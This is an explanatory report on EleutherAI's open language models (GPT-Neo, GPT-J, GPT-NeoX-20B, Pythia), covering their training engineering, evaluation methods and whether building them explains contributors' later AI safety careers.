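# EleutherAI's open language models and the Pythia suite as a training ground for AI safety researchers

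## EleutherAI, its models and what would count as transferable expertise

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains language models and publishes them for anyone to use and study. It began in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord, as a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had announced that year. Over the next two and a half years, the group released GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia suite of models.

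Many contributors later went into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They took jobs at start-ups, large AI companies, a government institute and universities. Building the models may have given them expertise they used in those jobs. But they may have been heading for safety work anyway, or been helped more by the friends and reputation they gained than by what they learned about training neural networks.

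### Language models and how people study them

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B has about 20 billion of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts them during training whenever the model makes mistakes.

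Pretraining is the first and costliest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its usual score is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the sum runs over N tokens of text. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, which makes it as unsure as someone guessing blindly among four options.

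Pretraining remains a useful skill. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of the company's models' perplexity on a private test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI treats pretraining as the source of abilities that later stages only draw out. Few people can practise it at full scale, because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

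While a model trains, engineers save copies of its weights, called checkpoints. Most outsiders see only the last one. Pythia exists so that researchers can use a whole series of checkpoints to study training dynamics, which are the changes in a model's abilities and internal structure during training.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else reliably. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on chosen material, such as medical records or examples of helpful answers. If a model has open weights, which its developer has published for download, anyone can fine-tune it, including people who want to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the weights once they have been published.

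Alignment and interpretability recur in the contributors' later careers. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Interpretability is research on what a model computes internally. David Bau, who works on interpretability at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of the field comes down to asking what information a network holds and what it uses that information for. Bau said that reading the numbers is easy, since a computer can record billions of signals in minutes, and that the hard part is making sense of them.

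One tool for that is the sparse autoencoder. Inside a running model each token becomes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a single number in the list rarely stands for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that turns the list x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f as closely as it can. In a common version, training minimises

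‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the price of each active feature. The hope is that a feature will switch on for something recognisable, such as legal language or French. Whether such features belong to the model or partly to the tool is unsettled. A project in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026), a mentoring programme, trains several sparse autoencoders on the model Pythia-160M from different random starting points and measures how far their features overlap, since earlier studies had disagreed.

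To compare models, researchers have to run the same tests in the same way on each one. EleutherAI wrote software for this, called the evaluation harness, and other laboratories adopted it.

### From a chat server to an institute

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded their server that July, at first under the name LibreAI. Leahy had already worked on a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and still had access to Google's AI chips from that attempt, according to EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year. The other early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members about how the group worked.

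EleutherAI needed text to train a model, and OpenAI had not released its own training data. EleutherAI's members assembled the Pile, 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, and published it at the end of 2020. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, then offered graphics chips for a much larger model in return for acknowledgement and a public release. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, after members had kept the finished weights on their hard drives for months. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022.

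Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told US senators in a written statement that three of these models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when released (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Phang and colleagues note that an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM was public before GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but they don't count it because it performed far worse than much smaller models. Even GPT-NeoX-20B was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

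Leahy and Black then left to start Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. Gao joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research, and Ben Wang, one of GPT-J's two developers, went there to work on language models. Stability AI hired most of the members who had experience with image generation. EleutherAI later called April to July 2022 its "identity crisis", when activity had moved elsewhere and people followed it. Other developers had also begun to release larger open models. By the end of the year, GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among public models, and the group no longer felt that researchers depended on it for access.

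Biderman spent that summer planning a reorganisation and used her Pythia project to draw people back to the server. The group released the Pythia models in December 2022 and the paper about them in 2023. In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors now doing research full time. Most of them had found it unsustainable to do cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit were to run the institute, and Leahy took a seat on its board. The NonProfit Times reported that the institute's researchers would concentrate on alignment and interpretability.

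As of late 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They still meet mainly on the public Discord server. The institute builds open datasets, training software and models, and studies how models learn and how to test them. It also works on safety, mostly on safeguards that keep working when anyone can download and alter a model. None of the three founders appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page. Biderman leads the institute, and Nora Belrose heads interpretability.

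### Four explanations for the same careers

Expertise transfers when someone gains a skill in earlier work and then uses it in later work that would have been slower or worse without it. A safety job after EleutherAI is not enough to show this, because contacts, reputation or an existing interest in safety could also explain the job.

If skills gained at EleutherAI explain contributors' later safety work, former contributors should be working on safety research that requires experience in pretraining or evaluation. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* is an example of such research. It filters dangerous material out of the text before pretraining so that the model never learns it, and testing this idea requires the ability to pretrain a model. Contributors' later tasks should also resemble their earlier ones. Someone who wrote training code for GPT-NeoX-20B should later be writing or directing training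 code, and should have been quicker at it than a newcomer. People who built models should do more of this work than people who only talked in the same channels.

Even where these predictions hold, skill does not fully explain why contributors went into safety, because knowing how to pretrain a model is at least as valuable to a company that sells AI products as to a safety team. According to EleutherAI, Biderman concluded in 2022 that it was very hard to keep volunteers while "teaching people skills that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year". High pay helps to explain why contributors left, but not why some chose safety while others, such as Wang and the image researchers at Stability AI, went to other kinds of work. At most, skill explains what people were able to do once something else had interested them in safety.

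If contacts rather than skill explained people's later jobs, members would move in groups, found companies together, or join organisations where someone from the server already worked, whether or not the new job resembled the old one. Leahy and Black's joint departure fits this pattern, as does the experience of Purohit, who told EleutherAI in 2021 that he had found his first stable employment largely through friends he made there. But people who build something difficult together also learn who is good at it, so a job that comes through a friend may still depend on skill that the friend has seen up close. A referral is therefore not clear evidence against the skill explanation.

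If contributors benefited through reputation, offers and funding would arrive soon after a well-publicised release and go to the people named on it, largely regardless of whether they had debugged the code or written a paragraph of the paper. Contributors who used pseudonyms or stayed off the author list would benefit less, even if they had learned as much. The new job might not require any model-building.

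If people went into AI safety because they were already interested in it, which is the main form of what researchers call selection, we should find safety careers even among EleutherAI members who built nothing. We should also find that people wrote or talked about alignment before they worked on a training run. Phang and colleagues say that the group had focused on alignment since its inception, with its own discussion channels and reading groups for beginners, and that other open research groups of the time paid the subject little or no attention. A server like that would attract people who were already worried about AI, which is a good reason to take this explanation seriously.

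By mid-2021 the group had also defended its releases on safety grounds. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research, interpretability above all, requires the weights of a large pretrained model, and that researchers should do this work before such models become dangerous. It also argues that most of the harm from GPT-3 came from the paper showing it was possible, so releasing a copy would add little. The group would not, however, release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. The post is strong evidence that the group shared a concern with safety before most of the careers began, but weaker evidence about any one person, because it appeared after months of building and was written on behalf of a collective whose members disagreed.

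Purohit's case is also evidence against the simple explanation that volunteers were already interested in AI safety when they joined. He wrote in 2021 that the server's attention to alignment had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time in his life. EleutherAI had this effect through its conversation, and a reading group could have done the same for someone who never saw any training code. Selection can also work through ability, because volunteers who finish a year of unpaid debugging were probably capable and stubborn before they arrived.

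### What evidence there is

EleutherAI worked in public, so it left unusually full technical records. Code, papers and years of searchable chat show who did what, but not what they gained from it. People have described what they gained mostly in anniversary posts and farewells, where they tend to be generous. When Leahy stepped down, he thanked EleutherAI for "the skills and friendships" he needed for his next steps, crediting two of the four explanations. Career records give employers and dates. Later papers are more informative because their methods show whether the work required skill in pretraining or evaluation, or just good general training in machine learning.

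None of this shows what would have happened otherwise. Answering that requires a comparison, such as one between the server's members who built models and the many who, by Phang and colleagues' account, joined no project and only took part in discussion. If those who only took part in discussion went into safety as often as those who built models, the building would look less important. But EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join, and a member was whoever claimed to be one, so nobody can say how many people only took part in discussion or what became of them. Those who built models had also chosen to do so, so the two groups already differed in that respect.

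No controlled study has tested this. The closest evidence comes from the first round of EleutherAI's summer mentoring programme, in 2025, which drew more than 500 applications. EleutherAI accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end. Those who finished reported that the programme had helped them win fellowships, find jobs or do better in the jobs they had. One participant, who went on to a fellowship, thought it had made the difference between looking like a serious researcher and looking like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI", which concerns reputation more than skill. EleutherAI has published nothing on how the rejected applicants fared, and because reviewers chose the 142, the two groups would have differed from the start. A mentored summer project is also a much smaller undertaking than building GPT-NeoX-20B.

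## The engineering record: what building GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B required

EleutherAI built its first models on donated hardware, using three separate codebases. GPT-Neo's code was too awkward to develop further. GPT-J's was much faster, but Ben Wang wrote it for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so GPT-NeoX-20B needed a third codebase. The records show what problems the volunteers faced and, for GPT-NeoX-20B, who worked on each one.

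### GPT-Neo and the trouble with TPUs

Training a model with billions of parameters takes more memory than one chip has, so engineers must split the model across many chips. In 2020 the chips available to EleutherAI were TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks and lends to researchers. To use them, the volunteers had to write their code in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They also needed Mesh TensorFlow, an add-on that lets a programmer name each dimension of a table of numbers and choose which ones to divide among the chips.

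Sid Black complained on the server that two functions for renaming a dimension had nearly the same name but did different things. The documentation was little help. Another member traced a crash to the order in which the program loaded its libraries. Moving one line to the top fixed the crash, which had occurred in only one Python installation. EleutherAI called this a representative example of what training GPT-Neo was like.

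The group regarded the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models as learning experiences on the way to far larger ones. But much of what members learned was specific to Mesh TensorFlow, and they mostly stopped working on the code after releasing the weights. CoreWeave's offer of GPUs in January 2021 had already let them start again on GPT-NeoX, using more widely used tools.

### GPT-J

By spring 2021, the new GPT-NeoX code could handle a model of 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed the machines needed to run it. In July, InfoQ (2021) reported that the code was public but there was still no model to download. Meanwhile, the TPUs were idle, and GPT-J began as a way to use them.

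Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the project and chose the model's design and settings. Wang ran the experiments and wrote the code, named Mesh Transformer JAX. It used JAX, a Google library for numerical computing that had matured since the GPT-Neo work began. Komatsuzaki reported that GPT-J trained at 151,000 tokens a second and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo at 148,000 on the same block of TPUs. GPT-J needs more than twice as much computation per token, so the new code was about 2.25 times as efficient. GPT-J's training run covered 400 billion tokens in roughly five weeks.

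Some of the gain came from design. Komatsuzaki doubled the size of each attention head, a unit that lets a token draw on earlier tokens, because fewer, larger heads ran faster with hardly any loss of quality. He left out more elaborate forms of attention designed to save computation because he judged that they would not help much at this size. The finished model performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

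GPT-J took far fewer person-hours than other large models, and Komatsuzaki credited the tools for that. EleutherAI likewise recalled that JAX had fewer pitfalls than Mesh TensorFlow. Practice within the group doesn't fully explain the improvement, because much of it came from changing libraries and because Wang, who worked on GPT-J, was not among the five people EleutherAI lists as GPT-Neo's authors.

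### Fitting 20 billion parameters onto 96 GPUs

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. It had twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, connected by InfiniBand, a fast network unlike any the group had used. EleutherAI reports that getting the software to run well on the cluster took two weeks of trial and error.

Each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. *Transformer Math 101*, a guide EleutherAI published in 2023, gives rules for estimating how much memory a model needs. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, which indicates which way to adjust the weight, and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and running averages of past gradients. Twenty billion parameters therefore need 320 gigabytes, the entire memory of eight GPUs, leaving nothing for the activations.

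*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team split each copy of the model across the eight GPUs of one server. With tensor parallelism of 2, two GPUs each held half of the large weight matrices in a layer, did half of the work and combined the results. With pipeline parallelism of 4, each of four such pairs held 11 of the model's 44 layers and passed its output to the next. The twelve servers therefore held twelve copies. Each copy trained on different text, and the program averaged the gradients across all twelve.

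This layout kept the heaviest traffic inside a server, where the links between GPUs are fastest. Only the gradients and the updated weights had to cross InfiniBand.

An assembly line wastes time while it fills and empties. To limit this, the program cut each copy's share of the text into 32 portions of four sequences. Thirty-two portions pass through four stages in 35 time slots, so each GPU stands idle for about 9 per cent of them. Multiplying up gives 12 × 32 × 4 = 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens in every training step, or about 3.15 million tokens. (Black and colleagues' text gives 1,538 sequences, a number that does not divide evenly among twelve copies.)

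Splitting the model eight ways left about 5 gigabytes of weights on each GPU. A technique called ZeRO spread the optimiser's data over all 96 GPUs, at 2.5 gigabytes each. Each GPU then updated only its own share of the weights and sent the results to its counterparts in the other servers. Storing all the activations would have taken far more memory, roughly 167 gigabytes per GPU by the guide's formulas. The engineers set the program to discard most of them and recompute them when needed, which cut this to about 4.4 gigabytes but required extra computation.

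The volunteers took these techniques from Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Their own contribution was to combine the two, find the settings that suited this cluster and keep the program running at a good speed for months.

### Inside the layers

GPT-NeoX-20B is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Black and colleagues mostly followed GPT-3's design and took their main changes from GPT-J.

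One change concerned word order. Attention compares a list of numbers from one token, the query q, with a list from another, the key k, by multiplying them together. The product is the same wherever the tokens stand, so the model needs some other way to know their order. GPT-3 adds a learned list of numbers for each position. Rotary position embeddings instead treat the numbers in q and k as pairs, each pair a point on a plane, and rotate each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i turns by

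θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) radians per token,

where d is the number of rotated dimensions. The first pair turns by a full radian from one token to the next, while the last one barely moves. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, then

(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = qᵀ Rₙ₋ₘ k,

so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where in the text they stand. Following GPT-J, the team rotated only a quarter of the dimensions, since early experiments showed that this gave the best balance between quality and speed.

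The other change was to the order of work within a layer. In GPT-3 the attention part goes first and the feed-forward part works on its result. With tensor parallelism, the two GPUs in a pair must stop after each part to exchange and add their half-finished results. Black and colleagues fed the same input x to both parts at once and added up the outputs, so that one exchange would do:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x)).

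This arrangement had raised speed by 15 per cent in Wang's code, and the loss early in training was about the same as with the usual order. LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard range and then applies a few learned adjustments.

The formula above shows what the team intended. What they actually trained was

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x)),

with a second, separately learned normalisation for the feed-forward part. It added about half a million parameters to 20 billion. By the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Small-scale tests afterwards found no difference in performance. The draft that Black and colleagues released with the weights in February 2022 describes the parallel layers without mentioning the mistake, while the later version of the paper sets out both formulas.

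The error was harmless, but the usual training graphs would not have exposed it, because a network with an unintended component still trains and its loss still falls. Someone had to compare the code with the design. Anyone who wants to trace how a model reaches an answer also has to know which design it really has. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for instance, the feed-forward part of a layer cannot use what the attention part of the same layer computes, because both take x as their input.

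The published settings could mislead readers in a similar way. The paper's text gives the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the configuration file gives a rate ten times higher, 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. The file is almost certainly right, because the text says the rate falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the file has it ending at 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. A reader who used the rate in the text would have trained a different and probably worse model.

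Trying several learning rates at full size was impractical, so the team estimated one from the values OpenAI had published for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. They used smaller experiments to settle other choices. They accepted that the settings were almost certainly not the best for their model, whose data and design differed from OpenAI's.

They also built a new tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and trained it on the Pile. It has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in computer code. A short Python function that took 55 tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser took 39 with the new one, and the Pile's validation text took about 10 per cent fewer. The new tokeniser used no fewer tokens on a separate collection of web text, so the gain came from fitting it to the Pile.

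### Counting the computation

A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again. For GPT-NeoX-20B,

D = 150,000 steps × 3.15 million tokens ≈ 4.7 × 10¹¹ tokens,

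C = 6 × 20 billion × D ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations.

There is another way to reach the total. Black and colleagues reported that each GPU sustained 117 teraFLOPS, or 117 trillion operations a second, and that training took 1,830 hours. That gives

96 × 117 trillion × 1,830 × 3,600 ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations,

which is 30 per cent more than the model should have needed.

The most likely reason is that the discarded activations had to be computed again. This takes up to one more forward pass, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8 and the total to 7.6 × 10²², within about 2 per cent of the hardware figure. The published configuration turns on this recomputation for every layer. Komatsuzaki's numbers for GPT-J have a similar gap. He got 5.4 petaFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations a second) by the simple count and 8.1 when he included attention and recomputation.

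The match is only approximate, because the simple formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. By the layer-by-layer count in *Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2023), this work adds about 5.6 per cent for a model of these dimensions. With both corrections, the total is about 8.0 × 10²² operations, and each GPU would have had to average 126 teraFLOPS to finish in time. The figure of 117 teraFLOPS may therefore leave out some operations.

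Lost time could also explain part of the gap. If 117 teraFLOPS counted only the strictly necessary operations, the run would have needed about 1,400 hours, and crashes and repeated steps would have taken up another 430 or so, or 18 days. The run did crash, and 1,830 hours is close to the whole period from early November, when the team created its public log, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, to late January, when the run stopped. Even so, 18 days would be a lot to lose out of 76.

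Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, prefers to count operations from a model's design and data when it can, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about how fully the chips were used. On that basis, 5.7 × 10²² operations is the better figure for comparing GPT-NeoX-20B with other models. That figure depends on the token count, though, and EleutherAI's retrospective gives a round 400 billion tokens, which would lower the total to 4.8 × 10²².

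Scaling tests, other trials and evaluation took the equivalent of 920 hours on the same machines in addition to the main run, a third of all the computing time.

### What went wrong during and after the run

Most teams at the time kept only a few checkpoints. EleutherAI wanted to keep all of them for later study, but nobody thought about where to store them until the GPT-NeoX-20B run had started. The weights alone take up about 40 gigabytes per checkpoint, so the 150 checkpoints the team meant to offer, one for every thousand steps, would fill 6 terabytes, not counting the optimiser data needed to resume training. The disk was too small, but the team thought it safer to leave the run alone and move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand. They forgot to do this more than once, and each time the disk filled up, the run crashed and someone had to repair the damage.

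The team also changed its plan midway through training. The model was still improving when it reached the end of the Pile, after about 300 billion tokens, so the team started on the same text again. The loss on held-out text kept falling. Other researchers had found that repeated text harms a model. Black and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they thought the finding was too common to dismiss. The team decided to continue by looking at graphs during a run that nobody could repeat, and in 2021 few people outside large companies had the chance to make that kind of decision.

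The team had publicly promised to release the weights on 9 February 2022, a week after announcing the model, and spent that week rushing to write and test. Black joked that the team had spread a language model over a great many GPUs, but four of its members together could not sort a list of words.

The team trained GPT-NeoX-20B in pieces and wrote code to merge them into a more usable form. A bug in that code lowered its scores, so EleutherAI's first announcement reported that the model did worse than FairSeq 13B, a smaller open model from Meta, on two standard tests. The paper reported better scores from the unmerged weights, but people kept asking about the disappointing results.

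EleutherAI later wrote that the original claim was untrue, but the paper's scores support that correction on only one of the two tests. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.0 per cent and FairSeq 70.9. On HellaSwag, where it must pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 53.5 per cent and FairSeq 55.4, a gap well outside the margin of error. Black and colleagues called the HellaSwag result largely inexplicable. Over all 32 tests, their model won 22, lost four and tied six.

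### How the evaluation harness scores a question

The team ran these tests with EleutherAI's evaluation harness. For a typical multiple-choice question, the harness does not ask the model to write anything. It places each possible answer after the question in turn and reads off the probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The score of an answer a, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, is

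score(a) = Σ log p(aⱼ | question, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1 and the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The harness takes the answer with the highest score as the model's choice and checks whether it is correct. With four options, random guessing is right about 25 per cent of the time.

This requires the probabilities themselves, which anyone can get from open weights but a company may withhold from users of its service. Testers also have to make choices, such as whether to adjust for answer length. Each extra token lowers an answer's total, so they sometimes divide by length.

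EleutherAI was surprised by how much scores on MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, depended on what counted as the answer. MMLU labels its options with letters, and the recommended method compares the probabilities of the letters alone. In one anatomy question, the model would have to assign the highest probability to "C". The team instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk". This change, which a human test-taker would hardly have noticed, raised scores by an amount comparable to the difference between a model of 6.7 billion parameters and one of 175 billion.

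A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that the test did not elicit it. Black and colleagues found another case when they compared scores with zero and five worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised GPT-J's scores by 5.3 percentage points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 6.0, but those of two FairSeq models by only 0.5 and 1.8. Earlier work on MMLU, which looked only at GPT-3, had concluded that examples did not help. Black and colleagues took this as a warning against judging a test by one model's results.

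The evaluations also had weaknesses that no scoring method could fix. In the notes accompanying *GPT-J-6B*, Wang and Komatsuzaki (2021) warn that nobody had removed test questions from the Pile, so the models may have seen some answers in training. The GPT-NeoX-20B team made many design choices to improve performance on code, but found coding tests harder and more expensive to run than expected and released the model without coding results. They also could not afford to run GPT-3 on every test they ran on their own models.

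### Who did what

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors. An appendix lists their contributions, with Black as lead developer and Stella Biderman as lead scientist and project manager.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | Black, Biderman, Eric Hallahan, Quentin Anthony, Samuel Weinbach |
| Scaling experiments and optimisation | Black, Biderman, Anthony, Weinbach |
| Position embeddings, code | Black, Hallahan, Michael Pieler |
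| Position embeddings, experiments | Biderman, Laurence Golding, Pieler |
| Tokeniser, code | Black |
| Tokeniser, experiments | Biderman, Jason Phang, Leo Gao |
| Other engineering | USVSN Sai Prashanth, Wang |
| Evaluations | Biderman, Gao, Jonathan Tow, Black, Shivanshu Purohit, Horace He, Golding |
| Implications for alignment | Gao, Connor Leahy, Laria Reynolds, Kyle McDonell |
| Environmental impact | Biderman, Hallahan |

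Only five of the 17 people credited with building GPT-NeoX-20B are listed under training infrastructure. Black and Biderman are the only two who worked on the infrastructure, the scaling experiments and the evaluations. Most of the others did one or two parts of the work. Seven people worked on the evaluations and four on the scaling experiments.

The people who wrote the paper's section on alignment were mostly not the people who trained the model. Of the four, only Gao is also credited with technical work, on evaluation and the tokeniser. This fits poorly with the idea that training a large model is what turned people towards safety. The section reports no experiments and instead lists research directions, such as reverse-engineering what a model computes, or using a language model to judge whether another system's behaviour matches human values.

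The appendix covers only one project, and Leahy, Reynolds and McDonell had all helped build others. Leahy is one of GPT-Neo's five authors, along with Black, Gao, Phil Wang and Biderman. Reynolds and McDonell are among the 17 authors of the evaluation harness. The appendix also doesn't include hours, so a name under "evaluations" could mean months of work or a weekend.

The acknowledgements list John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, among five people who commented on drafts. The volunteers got their attention because they had a large model to show. The project therefore gave contributors contacts as well as skills, and those contacts are another possible explanation for their careers.

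### Which of these skills safety research uses

Experience with evaluation is the most directly useful to safety researchers. People who test models for dangerous capabilities face the same problem EleutherAI had with MMLU, which is that a poor score may result more from the test than from the model. If they miss this, they may call a dangerous model safe. Gao, Tow and the others learned this by watching their own scores change. A careful reader could learn it from their write-up, but would probably be slower to suspect a particular score.

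Running experiments at scale was the skill the fewest authors practised. It includes using small runs to choose settings for a large one, splitting a model across GPUs and deciding whether a fault justifies restarting the run. Safety researchers don't need this skill to study a model someone else has trained, but they do need it when their question concerns pretraining itself, as in EleutherAI's later work on filtering dangerous text out of the training data.

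It is less clear how much knowledge of a model's internals depends on having built it. Black, Hallahan and Pieler had to understand rotary embeddings well enough to implement them, and whoever found the second layer normalisation had to read the code closely. Such familiarity helps in interpretability. But the weights and code were public, and the group said it released them so that outsiders could do this research. As an example of what earlier releases had made possible, Black and colleagues cite work by Kevin Meng, David Bau and others, who studied how to locate facts inside a language model they had not trained.

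The rest was general engineering, as useful outside safety work as in it: setting up InfiniBand, finding disk space, merging files, and tracking down the line that crashes a program. Much of it later became easier to learn from written guides. *Transformer Math 101*, which Anthony and Biderman wrote with Hailey Schoelkopf, advises that an A100 should manage about 120 teraFLOPS and that anything under 115 probably means a fault in the model or the hardware. The team that trained GPT-NeoX-20B at 117 teraFLOPS had no such guide. By 2023 the library used to train it was reaching 150, or 180 with a faster method of computing attention, and newcomers could start from published memory formulas and benchmarks.

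## Pythia: a controlled set of training runs and the people who ran it

The team that trained GPT-NeoX-20B promised to share the model's checkpoints with anyone who asked. About a year later, EleutherAI reported "zero serious requests". By then the group had released Pythia, a suite of 16 smaller models with public checkpoints. Two papers cited the Pythia models within a week of their release.

For Pythia, the team could reuse the GPT-NeoX code to fit models onto its machines. It had to take more care to make the training runs differ only in ways it intended, so that researchers could trace a difference between two models to its cause.

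### Sixteen runs that differ in two ways

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 6 layers and the largest has 36. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set of eight, they trained all the models on the same text in the same order, so differences in training text can't explain why the 12-billion-parameter model can do something the 1-billion one can't.

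EleutherAI's earlier models did not allow this comparison. Researchers often treated GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B as a series, but the group had trained them with different code and on slightly different data, presented in different orders. Nicholas Carlini and others still used them to study how memorisation grows with model size, and said repeatedly that nothing more suitable existed.

The Pythia team put consistency ahead of performance. It used GPT-NeoX-20B's parallel layers at every size, although other researchers had reported that these layers hurt the performance of models below 6 billion parameters. It also trained every model with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. For models under a billion parameters, this was four to eight times the usual batch size, and many researchers expected such large batches to stop small models from learning properly.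 Neither choice visibly hurt the models, which performed about as well as Meta's 2022 OPT models of the same size. The large batches also let the team train the 70-million-parameter model on 32 GPUs, when a standard batch could have used only four.

Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The Pile contains roughly 334 billion, so the standard models were not trained on all of it. The copy without duplicates contains 207 billion, so the models trained on that copy passed through it almost one and a half times. Earlier work had found that removing duplicates improves a model, but here it had no clear benefit. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the largest model scored 70.5 per cent when trained with duplicates and 71.0 without.

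The team saved a checkpoint before training began, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and after that at every thousandth step up to 143,000, for a total of 154 per model. The early checkpoints are close together because a network changes fastest at the start. At two bytes per weight, the collection takes up about 15 terabytes. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts it.

The checkpoints come with a record of the training text. EleutherAI's instructions for the suite, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explain how to download the Pile already shuffled and tokenized, exactly as the models received it. A small program extracts the text used in training between any two steps.

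The first version of the suite, released in December 2022, had inconsistencies between models. Three of the sizes used batches of 4 million tokens. The learning rate fell to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak in the others. One model was smaller than intended because of a typing error. Correcting these problems made no difference to test scores, so a developer who only wanted useful models could have left most of them alone. Biderman and colleagues retrained the entire suite, reran every experiment, and replaced the public models in March 2023. They put the total at 544,280 GPU-hours, about three times what the main run of GPT-NeoX-20B took. The one remaining irregularity is that the 1-billion-parameter model uses a different number format, because in the usual format its loss jumped late in training and never recovered.

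### Following one sentence through training

Suppose GPT-J can recite a sentence from a software licence. A researcher can search the Pile and count how often the sentence occurs. But GPT-J has no series of frequent checkpoints, so the researcher cannot tell whether the model learned the sentence the first time it appeared in training or the fiftieth, or whether the model could once recite other sentences but no longer can.

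With Pythia, the researcher can look up when the sentence appeared in training. If it appeared at step 70,500, the checkpoint at step 70,000 was saved before that appearance and the one at step 71,000 after it. The researcher gives both checkpoints the first half of the sentence and compares how they continue it. Later checkpoints show whether the memorization lasts, and because models of every size were trained on the sentence at the same step, the researcher can repeat the test on a model a hundred times smaller.

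A model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints, so any of them could have caused a change in its behaviour. The sentence may also appear elsewhere in the Pile. Even so, outsiders can test whether a model memorizes a passage because of when it appears in training, without training a model themselves.

### Changing the pronouns

Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the suite's uses with three case studies. In one, they tested whether the wording of the training text causes a model's gender bias. They took four of the models trained on deduplicated text, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and reran the last 7 per cent of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also reran the last 21 per cent this way.

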